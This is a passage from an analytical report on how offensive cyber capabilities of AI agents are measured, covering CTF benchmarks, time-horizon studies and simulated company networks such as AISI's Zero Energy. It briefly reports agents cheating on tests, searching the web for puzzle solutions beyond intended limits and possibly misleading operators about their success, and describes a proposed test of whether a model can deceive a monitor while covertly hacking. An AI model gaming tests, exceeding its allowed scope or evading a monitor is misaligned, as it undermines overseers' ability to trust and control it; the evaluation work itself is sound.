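Small suites make the problem worse. A model with a perfect score on 35 tasks could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, fail one in twelve tasks of the same kind. AISI's 70-task subset has only eight expert tasks, and a model that solves all of them could still fail almost one in three other tasks like them. Repeated attempts don't fix this, because they measure how reliably a model solves those eight tasks rather than how well it would do on new ones.

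Average scores can also rise from one model to the next while scores on some tasks fall. AISI's *More compute, more capability* mentions, in a note on future work, that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Anyone who needs an agent to carry out or defend against a particular kind of attack therefore can't assume that the latest model is the best at it.

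### Published solutions and convenient tasks

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. Competitors often publish their solutions after a CTF, and a model trained on one may reproduce the flag from memory.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing recent competitions. Nearly half of the Cybench tasks appeared after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the tested models. This protection stopped working as developers trained new models on newer data. The team also published the benchmark's code and data, so models could train on Cybench itself. Irregular notes that some older models' Cybench scores have since been lowered to correct for contamination.

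Still, contamination can't explain most of the progress. Irregular keeps its atomic tasks private and designs them to avoid overlap with published puzzles, so the models can't have merely memorised the answers. On the hardest of these tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and then reached about 60% by late autumn. Cybench scores more than doubled over roughly the same months. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, but its figures average over several models, so they don't isolate the contribution of any one of these. The NYU CTF Bench results are further evidence against memorisation, since Claude Opus 4.5 failed 41% of the tasks even though they were public.

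Choosing tasks that a computer can mark introduces a subtler bias. Finding a flag shows both the agent and the tester that the attack has worked, and if no flag appears, the agent can try again. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most in tasks like these, where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes, and less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy.

An intruder on a real network may get no clear sign that a stolen document is the important one, and can easily be mistaken about having found everything worth stealing. Because an agent can hardly be wrong about having a flag, CTF scores also understate how often agents would falsely claim success in a real intrusion. Even a recovered flag doesn't always reflect skill, since agents sometimes cheat.

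### Harder tests

Testers have responded by making the tasks harder, longer or more realistic. Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the agent an objective on current, off-the-shelf systems, with no planted flaw and no known path to the goal. Ordinary CTFs are least suited to testing whether agents can work under these conditions. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any challenge in FrontierCyber's top difficulty class. ExploitBench tests one skill, writing a complete exploit for a flaw the agent already knows about. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used it to compare the open-weight model Kimi K3 with closed ones.

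Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) takes another approach, asking agents to repair flaws as well as find them. On November 5, 2026, its eight best models scored within about five points of one another, although the top score of 80.36% appears to leave plenty of room for improvement. One of the eight, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.13 per test, compared with $3.66 for the leader. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5.

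These models may be about equally good at this kind of work. It may also be that most of them can solve the same three-quarters of the tasks and that the rest are flawed, ambiguous or far too hard. In that case the test has a ceiling well below 100%, and it can be saturated without any model getting a perfect score.

AISI still uses CTFs, but it now estimates how long a task a model can complete instead of counting how many it solves. That estimate also becomes unreliable when a model succeeds at nearly all of the longest tasks. The institute has turned to cyber ranges to test whole attacks. After it tested Mythos Preview, it warned that environments without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and said it would build ranges with active defences, including software that detects intruders on individual machines.

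## Trends in the length of tasks agents complete

A percentage score is of little use once the best models approach 100%, but testers can always add longer tasks. METR therefore measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. An agent with a three-hour horizon succeeds at the stated rate on tasks that would take an expert three hours, however long the agent itself takes.

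Three main studies have applied this method to hacking. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) was a hobby project by the software engineer Sean Peters. Lyptus Research, a non-profit that grew out of his work, followed in 2026 with help from security professionals, and AISI has estimated horizons on its own suite of tasks. All three found that horizons double within months, but their estimates of horizon length differ much more than their estimates of doubling time.

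### How the method works

Researchers first collect tasks of very different lengths and time human experts on them. They run each model on every task and record whether it succeeds. For each model they then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. Peters explains that the curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. METR's main idea was to use human time as the measure of difficulty:

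*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task would take an expert, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel and the model succeeds half the time. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

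Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope *a* of 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. It would complete 65% of 90-minute tasks and 35% of six-hour tasks. Setting *P* to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

*t*₈₀ = *h* / 2^(1.39/*a*)

With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of three hours has an 80% horizon of 36 minutes. A steeper slope of 1 would give 69 minutes. Ord's assumption of a constant risk of failure per minute, which produces a slightly different curve, would give 58. The same model can therefore seem much weaker in a study that reports 80% horizons than in one that reports 50% horizons, even if both used the same tasks.

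The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. The doubling time is the number of months this curve takes to double. There is some evidence for choosing an exponential. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, found that an exponential explained 87% of the variation between models, while a straight line explained only 46%. A hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a particular date, explained 82%, but small changes in the data moved that date a great deal.

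### Three studies of hacking tasks

Peters combined 552 tasks from five collections. Most were small terminal jobs that a person could do in one second to four minutes. The rest were CTFs, including all 40 Cybench tasks. He tested nine models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), and gave each one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTFs. The best models' horizon, meaning how long a person needs for tasks the models complete 50% of the time, had doubled about every five months and reached six minutes.

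The human times were the weakest part of the study. Only Cybench came with recorded times, so Peters estimated most of the others, often with help from an AI model. With only one attempt per task, the results also depended heavily on chance, which Peters considers the most likely reason the small o4-mini slightly outperformed larger models. In a late 2025 update, he kept the original figures, acknowledged that all his longer tasks were competition puzzles, and announced an extension led by Jack Payne.

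That extension became the Lyptus study. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, it tested 15 models, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, on 291 tasks whose human times the researchers calibrated with ten offensive-security professionals. The tasks came from the same five collections plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use flaws from real software. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, and every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 did better than either trend predicted, with 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed models, within the range of four to seven months that AISI later found for two other open-weight models.

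Lyptus's results improve on Peters's but are not an independent check on them. In a comment on *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a page on the research funding site Manifund, Peters credits two grants with leading to the formation of Lyptus. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, fully funded one of the grants. The published hacking study cost around $70,000, including about $10,000 to pay the experts who took part.

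AISI published its estimates in May 2026. It timed human experts on over a third of its tasks, used experts' estimates for the rest, and ran models in a simple scaffold with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend didn't depend on one release.

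| Study | Human times | Limit per attempt | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Mostly estimated with AI help | 15 or 25 tool uses on CTFs | 6 minutes at 50% (best models) | About 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Calibrated with ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

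AISI's November estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. The equal estimates suggest that agents weren't completing longer tasks only by occasional luck, since the 50% horizon should then have grown faster than the 80% one. Still, a horizon can't fully separate inconsistency from inability. A model with 50% success at some task length may solve every task half the time, or half of the tasks every time. On most of METR's tasks, repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that the second pattern is common.

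### Why the levels differ more than the recent trends

The newest models in the Peters and Lyptus studies are eight months apart. At one doubling every five months, the six-minute horizon in Peters would have grown to about 18 minutes in that time, well short of the three hours in Lyptus. The remaining tenfold difference probably comes more from how the studies measured horizons than from improvement in the models.

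Much of the gap between the two studies may come from the human times. Cybench records how long the fastest team took, which is much less than a typical expert would need, and Peters used those records to estimate the lengths of other puzzles. In a discussion of his study, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for his low horizons. The longest task in InterCode-CTF, a collection of beginners' puzzles, is 10 minutes in his study but 41 minutes in Lyptus's, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus report. The two studies may not have used exactly the same puzzles, but a fourfold difference is hard to explain by selection alone. Peters's limit of 25 commands would also have hurt the models most on long tasks, since that is very few for a puzzle that takes a person several hours.

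AISI's figure looks low next to Lyptus's mainly because it uses the 80% threshold. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes. Projecting Lyptus's result for Opus 4.6 back to September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 came out, gives just under two hours. The two estimates are fairly close, given that the studies used different tasks and experts.

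Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less. If every task takes an expert twice as long as the researchers think, every model's true horizon is also twice as long, and the curve rises at the same rate. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error varies with the length of the task. Suppose experts overestimate long tasks more than short ones, so that a task ten times as long as another appears 16 times as long. If the measured doubling time were 4.7 months, the true one would then be 5.7 months. AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks, so it can't rule out this kind of error.

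The choice of starting point can matter more. Peters and Lyptus both began with GPT-2, but Peters found a doubling time of 5 months and Lyptus found 9.8. If the horizon doubled every five months and reached six minutes in June 2025, GPT-2's horizon would have been a few hundredths of a second, far below the shortest task Peters used. Lyptus's study put it at about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The long trend therefore depends heavily on how researchers score models that could barely operate a computer. Peters, for example, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero on all the CTFs without running them. Lyptus's estimate since 2024 and AISI's since late 2024 avoid this problem, and their doubling times differ by only a month.

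### Comparison with software engineering

The six-minute horizon Peters found for hacking was also about a tenth of the one METR had found for software engineering at the time. Peters suggested that hacking might be harder for models because it involves long periods of exploration with little feedback, and because one wrong step can ruin an exploit without showing why. Both explanations are plausible and match the planning failures that Deng and colleagues saw in agents' transcripts. But METR had timed professional developers rather than winners of hacking contests, so the tenfold gap is poor evidence that models are that much worse at hacking than at programming.

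The rates of improvement are easier to compare. METR's original study found that the length of software tasks agents can complete doubled about every seven months. AISI recalculated the doubling time from METR's results for models since late 2024, at 80% success, and got 4.2 months, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. Including Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only slightly, to 4 months. One would expect similar rates if general improvements in models drive progress in both fields. The similarity also makes it less likely that the acceleration in hacking comes from a peculiarity of AISI's tasks, although much of the work in those tasks is a kind of programming.

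### When the models passed the trend

Claude Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would have grown to about 40 minutes at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, or to 27 minutes at the older estimate of 8 months. Neither trend would have reached eight hours before the second half of 2027. Yet Mythos Preview had a perfect record on AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 came close.

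Luck is an unlikely explanation. With the slope of 0.6, a model whose 80% horizon was 40 minutes would succeed at an eight-hour task about 31% of the time. If the tasks were independent, it would solve six of them less than once in a thousand tries. The comparison relies on Sonnet 4.5, which may have been below the trend for the best models of its time, but it would have had to be very far below to explain a result this large.

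Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a smaller jump in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined scores from about fifteen security benchmarks into one index instead of using human completion times. The index mostly measures the ability to write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index includes AISI's tests, so the two results share some data, but it also includes newer and harder benchmarks that the best models hadn't yet mastered.

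A seven-month lead at AISI's doubling time would put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at a little under two hours, well short of eight hours. The model may have been unusually good at the kind of long task AISI chose, those tasks may have been easier than their human completion times suggest, or progress on an index may not translate neatly into hours. Both sources support the conclusion that the model was ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

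Epoch AI attributes some of the confusion about Mythos Preview at the time to differences between its versions. An early version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the version that organisations received in April was much stronger. AISI's results also improved when it received a newer version. A chart with one point per named model can therefore miss large gains between versions of the same model.

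AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its calculation that month left out its simulated networks because it had only two. In December, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardened network, AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That result makes a stall in the spring unlikely, but no later estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks seems to have appeared.

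### Too few long tasks

The results that departed from the trend also made its next point hard to measure. To find where a model's success drops to 80%, researchers need tasks that the model sometimes fails. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours. If a model succeeds on nearly everything up to that length, the fitted curve may put its horizon at 15 hours or at several hundred, and researchers can't tell from the data which is right. AISI's narrow suite was therefore close to saturation for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, even though their percentage scores on expert tasks could still improve somewhat.

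A horizon estimate depends on the number of long tasks as well as their length. By the same calculation as for small CTF suites, a model that solves six out of six could still fail almost two in five similar tasks. Six more tasks of a different kind might have lowered the estimate considerably, or raised it.

AISI has kept the suite usable partly by capping the token budget at 2.5 million, which is small by 2026 standards. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Horizons depend on the token budget, as AISI notes elsewhere. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but it also means that the horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. A model that needs fewer tokens than another for the same attack will appear to handle longer tasks, even if both would have succeeded with unlimited budgets.

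The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its budget from two million to ten million tokens. But the longest task in the study took only 6.8 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The 10.5-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation beyond any task the model attempted, and it is better evidence that the smaller budget limited the model than that the model could do ten-hour tasks.

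The suite is still useful because the open-weight models that AISI compared with older closed ones in July 2026 fail often enough for the results to distinguish them.

### Sustained work, stealth and scope

Rising horizons are good evidence that agents have become better at sustained technical work. Long tasks give an agent more chances to forget its findings or keep returning to a dead end, so these weaknesses should shorten its horizon. A longer horizon does not show which of them has shrunk. It is also weak evidence of progress in chaining steps across machines, because the tasks in AISI's suite are self-contained.

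Nobody defended the targets in these tasks, so the agents faced no penalty for making noise that a defender could detect. If newer models complete longer tasks partly by making more attempts, their time horizons could grow even as they become easier to detect. AISI states that its results do not show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include active defenders.

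Poor judgment about scope can even lengthen an agent's measured time horizon. Peters caught several models searching the web for published solutions to the puzzles and had to restrict their network access to stop them. Had he not noticed, the flags they found that way would have counted as successes, making the models that broke the test's intended limits look more capable.

The method could in principle measure stealth if researchers counted only undetected successes. Peters suggested measuring such "covert horizons" in his funding proposal on Manifund. A model would do an ordinary software job while secretly pursuing a hacking objective, and another system would monitor it for signs of the hidden task. The horizon would be the length of the hidden tasks the model could finish without being caught. This would test whether a model can deceive a monitor, which is somewhat different from evading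 a network's defenders. Peters later reported that his early work on attacks and monitors had not led to a finished product, and the study that the grant produced measured ordinary horizons.

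## Simulated company networks across model generations

Time horizons are measured on self-contained tasks, so they don't measure whether an agent could spread from one machine to the rest of a network. Cyber ranges test this directly. In April 2026, the best model completed AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. By December, two newer models had taken over a much better protected network in every run that finished. These results are the strongest evidence that agents are overcoming their difficulty with long attacks, although no security team defended the networks. Agents have done less well on two collections of more varied attacks, so a perfect record on one network may not carry over to others.

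| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
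| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower come from two posts by AISI, and those for Zero Energy from Mathur.

### The Last Ones

AISI at first adapted public CTFs for its security tests. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these puzzles lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore set out to build its own ranges with varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the ranges on which it compared models up to spring 2026, still had no defensive tools or defenders, and agents were not penalized for actions that would trigger a security alert.

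The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. AISI also counts the steps the agent completes, even when the attempt fails.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished the attack. About two months later, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18.

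In its failed attempts, Mythos Preview got further than the *p*^*n* model predicts. In that model, every step carries the same risk of a fatal error, and an agent that finishes 30% of its attempts gets through only about 12 steps in the ones it fails. Some of the later steps may have been harder, or some attempts may have run out of tokens, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the token limit.

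Either explanation would also account for Opus 4.6's record. Under the same model, an agent that averages 16 steps should finish about 22% of its attempts and have only a 9% chance of failing ten in a row. The difference matters because a larger budget helps an agent that is running out of tokens, while an agent stuck at a hard step may need a skill it doesn't have.

AISI ran the oldest models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only up to 10 million tokens. These models might have got further with 100 million, but probably not by much, because AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets.

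The newer version of Mythos Preview finished six attempts out of ten, up from three. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, since two equally good agents with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement. GPT-5.5 finished three attempts, so the ability was not specific to Anthropic's models.

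Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much worse on The Last Ones than on AISI's self-contained tasks of 8 to 12 hours, where they had near-perfect records with far fewer tokens. The greater length of The Last Ones doesn't fully explain the gap. If the newer Mythos Preview had a constant risk of failure per hour of human work, as in Ord's model, a 60% success rate at 20 hours would imply 77% at 10 hours, but it never failed a long self-contained task.

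The most likely reason is that an agent on a network has to carry information and access from one machine to the next. AISI's estimates of human time are rough, so the comparison only suggests that in spring 2026 the best agents could chain steps across machines, but much less reliably than they solved long puzzles.

### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It has only seven steps, but models completed it later and less often.

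When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on this range, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the parts made up of ordinary IT systems. The newer version completed the whole attack, including the industrial part, in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 7% to 65%.

Step counts are useful for comparing models on the same range, but not for comparing the difficulty of different ranges, because designers decide what counts as a step. One step on Cooling Tower may involve as much work as several on The Last Ones.

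### Zero Energy

After testing Mythos Preview, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. On December 1, 2026, it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Mathur calls Zero Energy weakly defended, but AISI used that description for The Last Ones, in its statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

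AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps. The network has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it. Administrator rights in one forest don't automatically give an intruder rights in another. Help Net Security lists further protections:

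- a single sign-on system for users
- a dedicated workstation for administrators with special rights
- signed or encrypted traffic inside the network
- security software on individual machines

An agent starts on an attacker's machine that can reach the network but has no login credentials for it. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research forest's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI told the agents this goal but gave them no hints or internet access.

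Nobody deliberately planted a route to the objective in Zero Energy. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary for this point. An agent therefore had to find a route that the designers didn't know about, whereas on The Last Ones it can succeed by finding and following weaknesses that the designers planted.

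GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median time, which is a fairer guide, fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Running time also depends on how quickly the servers produce text, but the cost per success fell by a similar proportion, so faster servers probably don't explain all of the improvement.

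Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 22%. Even so, this record is much more consistent than any model's on The Last Ones, and it was set on a harder network. GPT-6.2 Astra also didn't need an unusually large token budget, since its median run would have fitted within the 100 million tokens AISI allowed on The Last Ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it came out only about two months before GPT-6 Astra. Because small errors compound over a long attack, a modest gain in reliability could produce such a sharp change. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been able to do most of the attack but lacked one skill that the Astra models had. In either case, the change from no successes to a perfect record overstates how much the underlying skill improved. Even so, the change in success rate is what matters to an organisation with a network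 like this one.

### Research during the attack

AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, describes how the Astra models dealt with the hardened services. The models formed hypotheses about how the services worked and designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI called this original and experimental security research and had not seen models do it before.

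AISI thinks the behaviour may reflect a greater ability to solve problems independently, but it may also seem new partly because of the range. On a network with a planted route, an agent can often succeed by recognising a familiar weakness, so it has less reason to investigate how a service works. Earlier models may have been capable of some of this research but never needed to do it.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same need for research and failed, which suggests that the range is not the whole explanation. A better comparison would include the strongest models from other developers. AISI has so far reported results for three OpenAI models and plans to test other companies' models later. Infosecurity Magazine therefore goes beyond the evidence when it describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The two developers' models faced different ranges, only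 one of which had a planted route.

Experimenting is especially useful on an undefended network because a failed attempt uses up only the agent's time and tokens. By Heelan's explanation of why mistakes matter, it would be much riskier on a network where defenders could notice an attempt and shut the agent out.

### How the test conditions affected the result

The most important flaw was a router misconfiguration that let the agents disguise connections from their starting machine as connections from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services, including the servers that control Windows accounts, without first taking over any of the outer machines. They still had no passwords, but Mathur quotes AISI as saying that they started from "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore didn't measure whether they could get through the outer layer.

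AISI's own review had missed the error, according to Diario TI. The agents had found another weakness that nobody planted, and real networks contain configuration errors too. But the error also let them bypass part of the security that AISI had spent months building. The successes are strong evidence that the Astra models can find an unplanted route once they can reach internal systems, but much weaker evidence that they could find one from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and test one starting position outside it and one inside.

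Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run company network:

- **Missing protections.** AISI turned off a group of Windows features that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive data, because they didn't work well inside the range's virtual machines. One of these, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets, so its absence may have made some parts of the attack easier.
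- **Older patches.** The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. This matters if the agents relied on flaws that a diligent company would have fixed by then.
- **No response.** The security software on individual machines worked automatically, but neither people nor AI systems investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder.
- **A narrow goal.** The agents had to recover one secret. They didn't have to find and copy the company's research, do damage or keep their access afterwards.
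- **Disabled safeguards.** As in most capability tests, the models ran without the restrictions that apply to public users.

The network differed from most real ones in ways that could have helped or hindered the agents. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts and security. It also had no real users and none of the old systems that companies accumulate, so the agents couldn't trick an employee or find a forgotten server, as an intruder on a real network might. But a larger network would have given the agents more machines to search and more information to keep track of.

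Infosecurity Magazine reports that the simulated network may have been more secure than many live ones. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British organisations without human help. AISI didn't test those organisations' networks, but his judgment is plausible because many companies have weaker security than Zero Energy. An attacker would still need a way in. Haigh also said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

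AISI says the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. That is reasonable for the models' skill, but the success rates can't be taken as a minimum for real networks with similar protections, because the router error and the missing defences could have raised the rates.

These conditions don't easily explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models. If all three models faced the same router error, patches and missing protections, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same help and still failed. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the prediction that any of them could take over a particular company's network.

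### Whole attacks in Irregular's scenarios

CyScenarioBench, a set of ten scenarios from Irregular, tests whole operations against more than one target. An agent has to plan an attack, adapt its plan and recover when intermediate steps fail. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59%. Irregular ran the evaluation with OpenAI, which developed the models, so it is not fully independent, but GPT-6 Astra did less well on it than on Zero Energy.

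GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If each scenario counts equally, its average success rate on those nine was about 66%, so it failed about a third of the time at attacks it was able to complete. Inconsistency between runs was still a limitation, even though the model had succeeded in all 11 runs on Zero Energy.

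That contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent with a 59% success rate would succeed 11 times in a row only about three times in a thousand. Irregular may have used a smaller budget or a different scaffold, and some of its scenarios may be harder than Zero Energy. The router error may also have removed an obstacle that would have stopped some runs. Whatever the reason, repeated runs on one network show only how reliably an agent attacks that network.

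Irregular's shorter tests help separate the difficulty of individual skills from the difficulty of combining them. GPT-6 Astra averaged perfect scores on the short network attack and exploitation tasks but failed 41% of the time on whole operations. The gap was wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also did well on the short tasks. Agents are quickly getting better at chaining steps, but this remains harder for them than the individual steps.

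### Three layers at a time

Jiang and colleagues tested the same weakness on many more networks. Their benchmark, RangeBench, contains 1,148 ranges, each with three layers and one vulnerable machine per layer. An agent has to break into the first machine to reach the second, and into the second to reach the third.

The researchers built the ranges automatically from 239 flaws in real software. An agent first attacked each flaw separately and recorded what an intruder needed to use it and what the intruder gained. Another part of the system then linked flaws when one gave the intruder what the next required. For example, a flaw that only lets an intruder read files can't lead directly to an attack that requires running commands. Finally, an agent with a working method for each flaw attacked the complete network, and the researchers kept the range only if the agent succeeded.

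This last check shows why chaining steps takes more than being able to do each one separately. Of 1,840 networks whose parts appeared to fit together, only 62% passed, even though the agent already had a working method for every flaw. A method that works from the attacker's own machine can fail from a machine inside the network, perhaps because a firewall blocks a connection or a necessary tool is missing. Some failures may have come from the agent, which had at most 300 turns and one hour, rather than from a real incompatibility.

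In the main test, agents without these ready-made methods failed to complete the attack in between 24.5% and 47% of the runs where they took over the first machine. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a substantial gap between getting a foothold and sustaining an attack.

Much of the gap could come from agents having to pass several stages in a row, even if they are no worse at the later ones. An agent that has taken over the first machine still has two stages left. If those were equally hard, a 24.5% failure rate would correspond to about 87% success at each stage, and a 47% failure rate to about 73%. To find out whether moving through a network adds difficulty, researchers would need to test the agent on the same second and third flaws separately.

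Every range in RangeBench has a planted route made from publicly known flaws, so success doesn't show that an agent could find a new route. The 1,148 ranges contain only 287 attack chains, because the researchers placed each chain in four networks with different amounts of other equipment. This lets them study whether a larger network distracts an agent. Their validation limits also exclude attacks that need many hours of work.

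### Which limitations the ranges test

Range results are most relevant to whether agents can chain steps across machines, find routes that nobody planted, and perform consistently between runs. The evidence that chaining has improved is strong, because newer models did better on both AISI's networks and Irregular's scenarios. The evidence on unplanted routes comes from one network with a faulty router, so it shows that agents have at least partly overcome this limitation but not how far the ability extends. Consistency has also improved, but GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's scenarios show that it still depends heavily on the task.

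The ranges also provide indirect evidence about memory, repetition and false beliefs about success. Suppose, for illustration, that a run on Zero Energy takes 500 commands. An agent with a 78% success rate, about the lowest that fits GPT-6.2 Astra's record, could make a fatal error at most about once in 2,000 commands. An agent doing experimental work very likely makes mistakes more often than that, so the Astra models probably noticed most of their mistakes and recovered from them. An agent that kept forgetting its findings, repeating failed approaches or believing that failed steps had worked would have struggled to finish every run.

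This doesn't show that the model alone overcame those weaknesses. Deng and colleagues predicted that planning failures would persist unless the scaffold included a planner and a memory. The Astra models' success counts against that prediction only if AISI's scaffold lacked them. Agents could also reach the correct final result and still mislead an operator about the obstacles they met during the attack.

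Tool use and exploit development probably improved too, since the Astra models built and repaired tools to attack services they had to investigate first. Irregular's exploitation tasks are more direct evidence of this because they test that skill separately.

The range results are little help in assessing how noisy the agents are or how well they judge what is in scope. Agents could set off alerts without anyone responding, and on Zero Energy, where the internet was off, they had few opportunities to touch anything outside the simulated company.

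## Real software: what developers and their testers report

Zero Energy tested whether agents could find an unplanted route through one invented company. Developers and their contractors have tested the same ability on browsers, operating systems and databases that people use every day. Between July and November 2026, the best agents became much better at finding flaws in this software and writing exploits for them. Some of the flaws were zero-days, which the software's makers did not yet know about. Weak exploit development is therefore fading quickly as a limitation. But most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models, and no agent has solved the hardest class of tasks set by their contractor Irregular.

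### Who chooses the tests

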